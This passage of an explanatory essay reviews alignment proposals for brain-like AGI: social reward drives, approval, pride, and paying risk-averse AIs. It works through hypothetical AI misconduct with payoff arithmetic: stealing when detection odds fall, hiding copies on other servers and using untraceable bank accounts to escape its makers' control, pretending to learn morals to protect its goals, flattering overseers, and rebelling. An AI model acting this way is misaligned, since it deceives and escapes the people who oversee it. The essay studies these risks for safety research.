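Byrnes explains the difference by comparing how language models and people produce words. A language model that predicts the next word can output that word. A person who predicts what someone else will say is predicting a sound, and the brain can't directly convert that prediction into the throat and mouth movements needed to say it. People do copy each other, but Byrnes argues that they need a motive, such as the wish to be like someone they admire. A brain-like AGI without such a motive could learn exactly how honest people behave without being inclined to behave that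 way itself.

The language-model results give only indirect support to the worry about brain-like AGI. They show that reward training can override restraint in a system that had plenty of it, and a system that had not copied restraint from people would have less to override. But the cheating came from flawed scores on particular tasks, and a machine that learned for years among people would face very different rewards. It might also behave worse in one respect, because the AGI that Byrnes has in mind could plan for years, whereas Qi and colleagues' model pursued reward only within the current task.

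## Which restraints would carry over to a brain-like AGI

Programmers would write the reward function of a brain-like AGI, whereas the human one evolved. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, Byrnes imagines that a team has worked out how the brain learns and plans, has built a machine that does the same, and asks him what its reward function should be. So far the machine pursues its reward with no concern for people, and lies or cheats whenever that helps. It needs far less computing power than most people expect, and other teams are at most a year or two behind. These pessimistic assumptions describe the case in which the reward function matters most, because m, the internal penalty for wrongdoing, starts at zero and there is little time to raise it.

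### Opportunity and dependence

A weak AGI might behave well for the same reasons as the clerk with no conscience. Suppose it could steal 100 from the company that runs it, with a 0.1 chance of detection. It would lose 500 if it were shut down and 200 if the company stopped cooperating with it, and it gives the future a weight of 0.9.

100 − (0.1 × 500) − (0.9 × 200) = −130

Later, the AGI has hidden copies of itself on nine other computers, so losing one copy lowers its payoff by only 50. It has found a way to steal with a detection chance of 0.01. It also earns its own income, so the company's cooperation is worth only 20 to it. The same theft now has a net value of 100 − 0.5 − 18 = +81.5, although the AGI's motives haven't changed.

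Copying is also risky for the AGI, because one careless copy could expose the rest. If people have a 1% chance of noticing each copy, and these chances are independent, they have a 63% chance of noticing at least one of 100. Copying therefore reduces the damage from a discovery more reliably than it reduces the chance of being discovered.

Dependence on people in general would probably restrain an AGI for longer than fear of any particular overseer. An AGI needs electricity, chips and repairs, which people currently provide. In the repeated game that described Leopold's position, the strong side stopped cooperating once it could do well enough in a permanent conflict. An AGI without robots would do very badly in a conflict with everyone, because its computers would soon stop.

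A brain-like AGI could free itself from dependence on any one employer. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that runs 100 copies on 100 servers and pays for them from 100 untraceable bank accounts, each with its own source of income. One company's offers and threats would have little influence on such an AI. It would still need the power grid, so it would have a reason to keep most people alive and working. That reason would last only until robots could mine, build and repair without people, and the AI would have a reason to get such robots built sooner.

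### Long plans that nobody needs to admire

Developers have a strong commercial reason to give an AGI a long planning horizon, since a machine that can run a business for years is worth more than one that can plan only a few hours ahead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts this in an essay about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But he points out that customers who want results within a few years aren't asking for a machine that cares about the whole future of the universe. He also thinks short-sighted AIs would be good enough for many jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behavior.

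A developer could therefore keep some machines short-sighted on purpose. This would give little protection against a competitor's machines, and even a machine that plans only ten years ahead would have time to take over a company or a government.

An AGI would also lack the reliance on pride that seems to discourage people from long, shameful schemes. Byrnes thinks people stick with a long plan mostly because they feel proud of it from the first day, so a secret fraud is hard to sustain. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he expects an AGI without Approval Reward to have preferences about the future and choose whatever actions would satisfy them. If so, it would find a secret plan no harder to stick to than a public one.

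### Norms and social drives

An AGI that lived among people would learn their norms as facts, much as psychopathic people do. Whether it followed them for their own sake would depend on its reward function. Byrnes says a desire can affect the person who has it in three ways. They may act on it, other people may detect it, or their own reward system may react to the thought of it. He thinks the third is the main reason people care what they want as well as what they get. For example, a person can crave candy and wish they didn't, because part of their reward system responds to what an admired friend would think of the craving. A behaviorist reward function has no such part, so an AGI trained with one would have no reason to wish it were honest, except for what honesty would gain it.

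A good upbringing might not restrain a brain-like AGI. People are fairly relaxed about their values changing over the years, and often admire others who are open to such change. But an AGI that wants something to happen next week has a reason to make sure it still wants it tomorrow, because otherwise it might stop working toward it. Byrnes therefore expects an AGI without Approval Reward to protect its existing goals. If those goals were ruthless when its makers began to teach it morals, it would treat the lessons as a threat or pretend to learn.

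People could rely on institutions instead, and design them on the assumption that everyone is a potential thief. Byrnes thinks this is extremely hard, and cites decentralized autonomous organizations, which run on cryptocurrency networks according to rules written in code. In about a decade they have achieved little outside those networks, and hackers have sometimes robbed them. The betting market Polymarket handles money securely, but has trouble when someone must decide what happened in the real world. The comparison with an AGI isn't exact, because its makers could inspect its memory, which nobody can do with a human thief.

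Social drives will be missing unless programmers put them in. Byrnes says that nobody knows how to do this yet, and that researchers almost always give learning agents behaviorist reward functions. Even a correct copy of the human drives might work differently in a machine that didn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Companies racing each other might not bother to add social drives. But programmers could add them directly, unlike the other restraints, and people might then be able to teach the machine norms too.

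### Why sympathy needs approval

Byrnes would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two rewards that make people enjoy hurting or provoking their enemies. In the formula for social reward, F × A × P, this means never letting F, the friend-or-enemy setting, fall below zero. He thinks a machine without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that a machine that never felt spite might be unable to recognize it in others, because his proposed circuit uses one's own feelings to read other people's. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter doubted that the friendly and hostile rewards can be separated, and suspected that whatever makes a mind capable of friendship also makes it capable of enmity.

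A machine with only sympathy would still be ruthless, because it would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible and care about nothing else. Suppose someone gets a pleasure of 3 from ordinary life and 10 from lying strapped to a table on a heroin drip. The machine would gain 7 for each person it strapped down, however much they objected beforehand. It might even kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

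The desire for approval gives the machine a reason to respect the objections. Suppose the plan otherwise has a value of 7, but the people the machine admires are horrified by it. If their horror counts −20 when the machine thinks about carrying out the plan, the total is 7 − 20 = −13. Byrnes expects this desire to make the machine proud of following norms and respecting other people's wishes, as it does in humans.

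But this works only if the machine cares what people think of the plan now. The drugged people might adore the machine, and if it looked forward to that adoration and counted it as +30, the plan would be worth 7 − 20 + 30 = +17. Byrnes accepts that a superintelligence with an ordinary human desire for prestige would brainwash people into being fans, then alter their brains so that they could admire it even more.

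A ruthless machine without social motives would need a harmless goal to be safe, and Byrnes doesn't know of one that would also help protect the world from other ruthless machines. If the goal is for people to like the machine's advice right away, the advice will be optimized to be convincing instead of correct. If the goal is for people to be pleased in the long run, the machine has a reason to take control of them. Byrnes has ideas for making an AGI pursue simple, concrete targets, but not for making it pursue something like "what people would want if they knew more".

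To build in the two rewards, programmers would first have to find or create the machine's concepts of human feelings and label them so that the reward function could detect them. Byrnes leans toward letting the machine learn these concepts from many hours of video and then searching its model for them. Next, the machine has to use the concepts when it notices people, and face and voice detectors could trigger this. Finally, those thoughts have to produce reward. Video could teach sympathy, but approval needs live conversation because people have to be able to react to the machine itself. The programmers could choose whom the machine admires.

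### Whom the machine would care about

A brain-like AGI might feel sympathy for too few things or too many. If it didn't recognize people as deserving sympathy, it could be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. If it sympathized with teddy bears, it might spend resources on them that people needed.

Byrnes would tune the detectors to respond to people but not animals. He reasons that people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice, and that the AI would act on that wish. This seems a weak protection for animals, since people accept factory farming when it makes meat cheaper.

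Even in humans, good detectors wouldn't be enough to determine who gets sympathy. Some people think of bees as little automatons until a friend starts caring about them, and then they care too. People also look away from suffering because sympathy hurts, and a machine would have the same reason to look away if it found sympathy painful. A commenter worried that concern might fade with geographic or ideological distance. If it falls with the square of the distance, someone ten times as far away counts a hundredth as much, and if it falls with the fourth power, a ten-thousandth as much. A machine like that could be kind to its makers and treat foreigners roughly as King Leopold II treated the Congolese.

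### Virtue when nobody could catch it

Approval might keep people decent only because others could catch and shame them. The evidence that power corrupts is some support for this view. Byrnes went back and forth on the question for a long time, and he presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he habitually pictures himself getting caught. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could think of lies so safe that getting caught would make no more sense to it than a spherical octagon does to us. It would then never picture getting caught, so nothing would hold it back from lying.

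The optimist replies that people can want to look good in the eyes of a cartoon character, even though it will never catch them misbehaving, and that hardly anyone tries to trick the character into liking them. The pessimist accepts this for the short term, but thinks that pride goes wrong over time unless real people sometimes approve or object. The optimist answers that, if so, some mechanism in the brain must make this feedback from real people necessary, and programmers might be able to adjust that mechanism in an AGI.

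The cartoon character is good evidence that pride doesn't need a real audience at every moment, but much weaker evidence that pride would survive for centuries without one, because the people who feel it grew up among others who could shame them.

Byrnes thinks the right kind of pride could restrain a brain-like AGI, but fear of getting caught could not. An AGI that behaves well only out of fear will wait until it has a very good plan for misbehaving without getting caught.

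### When goals wear down virtues

An AGI with both rewards would have goals about the future, such as less suffering, along with virtues that limit how it pursues them. The goals might gradually override the virtues. For example, an AGI that wanted a universe of hedonium but also wanted to respect social norms could gradually shift the norms until people welcomed hedonium. AI safety researchers call the general problem the "nearest unblocked strategy", because an agent that can't use a forbidden strategy will look for the most similar one that is still allowed.

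Byrnes's optimist replies that a machine that was proud of respecting people would notice that it was steadily changing what they wanted, and would object. The optimist adds that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful AGI could foresee the drift. The pessimist complains that the optimist wants the machine to ignore consequences when that prevents ruthlessness but consider them when that prevents drift. The optimist answers that a machine can care about its whole life story, including both being kind now and leaving behind a good future. The pessimist points out that these two goals will still sometimes conflict.

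The optimist's most concrete argument is that there should be an intermediate strength at which sympathy matters but doesn't override everything else. If sympathy is overwhelmingly strong, the machine maximizes pleasure, and if it is vanishingly weak, it has no effect. Suppose each plan is worth s × pleasure + pride, where s is the strength of sympathy.

| Plan | Pleasure | Pride | Value at s = 0.1 | Value at s = 0.3 | Value at s = 0.6 |
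|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help people, slightly against custom | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Drug everyone | 100 | −50 | −40 | −20 | +10 |

The machine does nothing when s is 0.1, helps when s is 0.3 and drugs everyone when s is 0.6, so in this example the optimist is right. But suppose it invents a drug that gives a pleasure of 1,000. Drugging everyone now beats doing nothing whenever s is above 0.05, while helping beats doing nothing only when s is above 0.2, so no setting makes the machine choose to help. A more capable machine will find more extreme options, so a balance that works at first might not last.

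A brain-like AGI would be safer if it felt worse about doing wrong the more it stood to gain, as people in the lost-wallet experiment seem to have felt.

### Two routes to pride

Whether pride can restrain a powerful machine also depends on what it is proud of. Byrnes distinguishes two ways of becoming proud of something. On the "person-first" route, for example, Bob takes pride in knowing about wine because the people he admires do. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. When he meets someone else who is excited about it, some of his excitement turns into admiration for them, and he becomes proud of being the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes suspects that there is also some crosstalk between thoughts, so that Bob's own pleasure in wine affects how he thinks others see him, but he is still unsure how this would work.

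For an AGI, the person-first route has a problem. Suppose programmers make the machine want the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh approves of honesty, but he also approves of lies that he believes. Because he shows that he is pleased in both cases, the machine will tend to learn to come across well, whether or not it is honest. Programmers might hope that it learns real honesty first, and then stop the learning at that point, but Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn because it predicts Hugh's immediate reaction.

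He prefers the desire-first route, starting from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These desires alone would not make a machine safer, since any capable agent wants to avoid confusion. But he thinks they can grow into pride in being clear and honest with other people, which is how he explains his own scrupulous honesty.

The machine Byrnes has in mind would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study how to protect the world from ruthless superintelligence and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the other plans he can think of seem even worse to him. People might not believe the machine. It might also escape and act alone if it cared too much about the future, and it would work on the wrong things if it cared too little.

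The evidence for this route is thin and comes mainly from one man's understanding of himself and his impression of colleagues with a similar temperament. Plenty of people love understanding things without being especially honest, and a machine that hated confusion might become proud of being clever. Byrnes admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about humans would invent such a roundabout design. He hopes to find a simpler principle behind it, and plans to compare his theory with research on why people's personalities differ.

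### Whether the machine should keep learning what is good

Programmers would have to decide when to stop training the machine's reactions. Suppose they label some of its statements as honest or dishonest, and a learned predictor turns the labels into something like a gut feeling. If they never stop labeling, the machine may one day mislead them in a way they can't recognize. They will then label the deception as honest, and the machine will learn to feel good about it. If they stop after a year, the predictor keeps what it has learned while the machine's other ideas go on changing, so the reaction it learned for dishonesty may end up attached to concepts that no longer mean the same thing.

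Values raise a similar dilemma. If the programmers permanently fix a value such as "torture is bad", they rule out some moral progress, and the value may no longer work as intended when technology and ideas change radically. But if they fix no values, they can't predict the machine's eventual goals.

Byrnes finds every option unacceptable, but thinks the machine will mostly have to keep updating, with its values left open to change, because human societies already live this way. He hopes it would use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. A commenter similarly proposed an AI that predicts where a change to itself would lead and refuses the change if it would end in torture. Both ideas require the machine to have good values at the start. The comparison with human societies is also of limited comfort, because later generations can correct earlier ones, whereas a machine that controlled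 the world might leave nobody able to correct it.

In the same post, Byrnes corrects his earlier idea that pausing this kind of learning goes with not being ruthless. That idea would have made the gate on learning, which stops compassion from fading when nobody is around, look like a source of kindness. He now thinks pausing alone leads to things like phobias and excessive caution. In his story about a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, he refuses to press it because his reward system responds to the belief that they are happy. A gate can preserve a reaction like that, but the reaction must already concern the right thing.

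### Safe without being human-like

Carlsmith doubts that a safe AI needs human-like motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AIs with a tangle of alien desires, and that a superintelligence pursuing them will destroy everything people care about. Carlsmith agrees that alien desires would be disastrous in a machine trying to optimize the whole future. But he would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks this target leaves more room for error.

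He illustrates the difference with two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some strange cases. If the second AI never meets a strange case that matters, it is as safe as the first. Programs that recognize cats make mistakes that no human would, but they are still reliable enough to use. An AI that searched for the most cat-like image possible would end up at extreme cases, where small flaws in its concept of a cat matter much more.

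The refusal has to apply to the act itself. An agent that only wanted fewer lies in the world would tell one lie now to prevent five later, but an agent that refuses to lie would not. This refusal is a form of m in the sum, and Carlsmith accepts that it has the usual weaknesses. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. A large enough gain will outweigh a refusal that is too weak, and a refusal that is too strong will make the AI too cautious to be useful. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in machines smarter than people.

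His optimism comes partly from today's language models, which learn human concepts early and often behave well in unfamiliar situations. This evidence applies less to a brain-like AGI, which wouldn't start by imitating human writing. His argument about room for error still applies, but someone would have to write a reward function that produces the refusal. If programmers reward only the obedience they can see, the machine may just learn to appear obedient.

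### Paying a cautious AI

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose another motive for restraint that doesn't require kindness. They suggest training AIs to prefer a small, likely payment to a small chance of something enormous. They think similar caution is probably a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. This fits the finding that risk tolerance predicted crime among young Danish men better than impatience did.

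Their main example is an AI that values a wealth of w dollars at

**u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)**

Suppose an AI values having nothing at 0, $100 at 0.63, $394 at 0.9806, and the whole universe at 1. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing, rebelling has an expected value of 0.50. If people offer the AI $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay, the offer is worth 0.51 × 0.9806, or just over 0.50, so the AI accepts. Spread over time, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe to cooperate.

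The AI could be too cautious. If it were much more risk-averse, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than wait for a 51% chance of $394. But a wide range of risk aversion would work. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the example would need about $3.94 million, which could still be worth paying for very valuable work.

Trainers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carried over. Forethought reports early experiments in which caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with enormous stakes.

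In an online forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic said that cautious AIs might merely delay a takeover until it was more likely to succeed. Another pointed out that an AI with good aims sometimes has to take risks, for example to solve a hard safety problem. A defender of the proposal answered that people could learn a lot in the meantime. They could give an AI some money to spend freely, and if it bought paperclips, they would know it didn't share their goals.

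Byrnes doubts that payment can buy good advice on the most important problem, how to stop somebody else's ruthless superintelligence. In one example, an AI can rebel, offer a flattering plan that people will accept but that won't work, or offer an honest plan that will work if they accept it. The payment is $500, which the AI values at 0.99. If a plan fails or people reject the honest one, the rival superintelligence destroys everyone, including the AI.

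| What the AI does | Value if people pay at once for an accepted plan | Value if people pay only after the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels, with a 50% chance of success | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offers the flattering plan | 0.99 | 0 |
| Offers the honest plan, with a 40% chance of acceptance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Offers the honest plan, with a 60% chance of acceptance | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The AI flatters people if they pay it immediately. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the work, and in this example that removes the reason to flatter. But the AI will still rebel unless it thinks an honest plan has a better chance of being accepted than a rebellion has of succeeding. Byrnes thinks people might well reject an honest plan, because he expects any plan that works to involve drastic and unpopular measures.

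People could instead let the AI carry out its plan without checking it. Byrnes replies that the AI would then already be free and could take what it wanted without any risk. He adds that an AI with a hundred incomes would have little interest in one more payment. A defender of the proposal answered that, with this kind of risk aversion, an AI's choices don't depend on how rich it already is. This is correct if the AI would keep its existing wealth whatever it chose, because the extra wealth shrinks all the differences in value between its options by the same factor. But this risk aversion doesn't help when rebellion is nearly certain to succeed. If the AI thinks a rebellion has a 99% chance of success and that there is only a 95% chance people will pay, no payment is large enough to make it cooperate.

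Forethought accepts this limit and hopes that people could hire less powerful AIs first and use their work to make later ones safe. In the scenario Byrnes assumes, people may have only months to do that.
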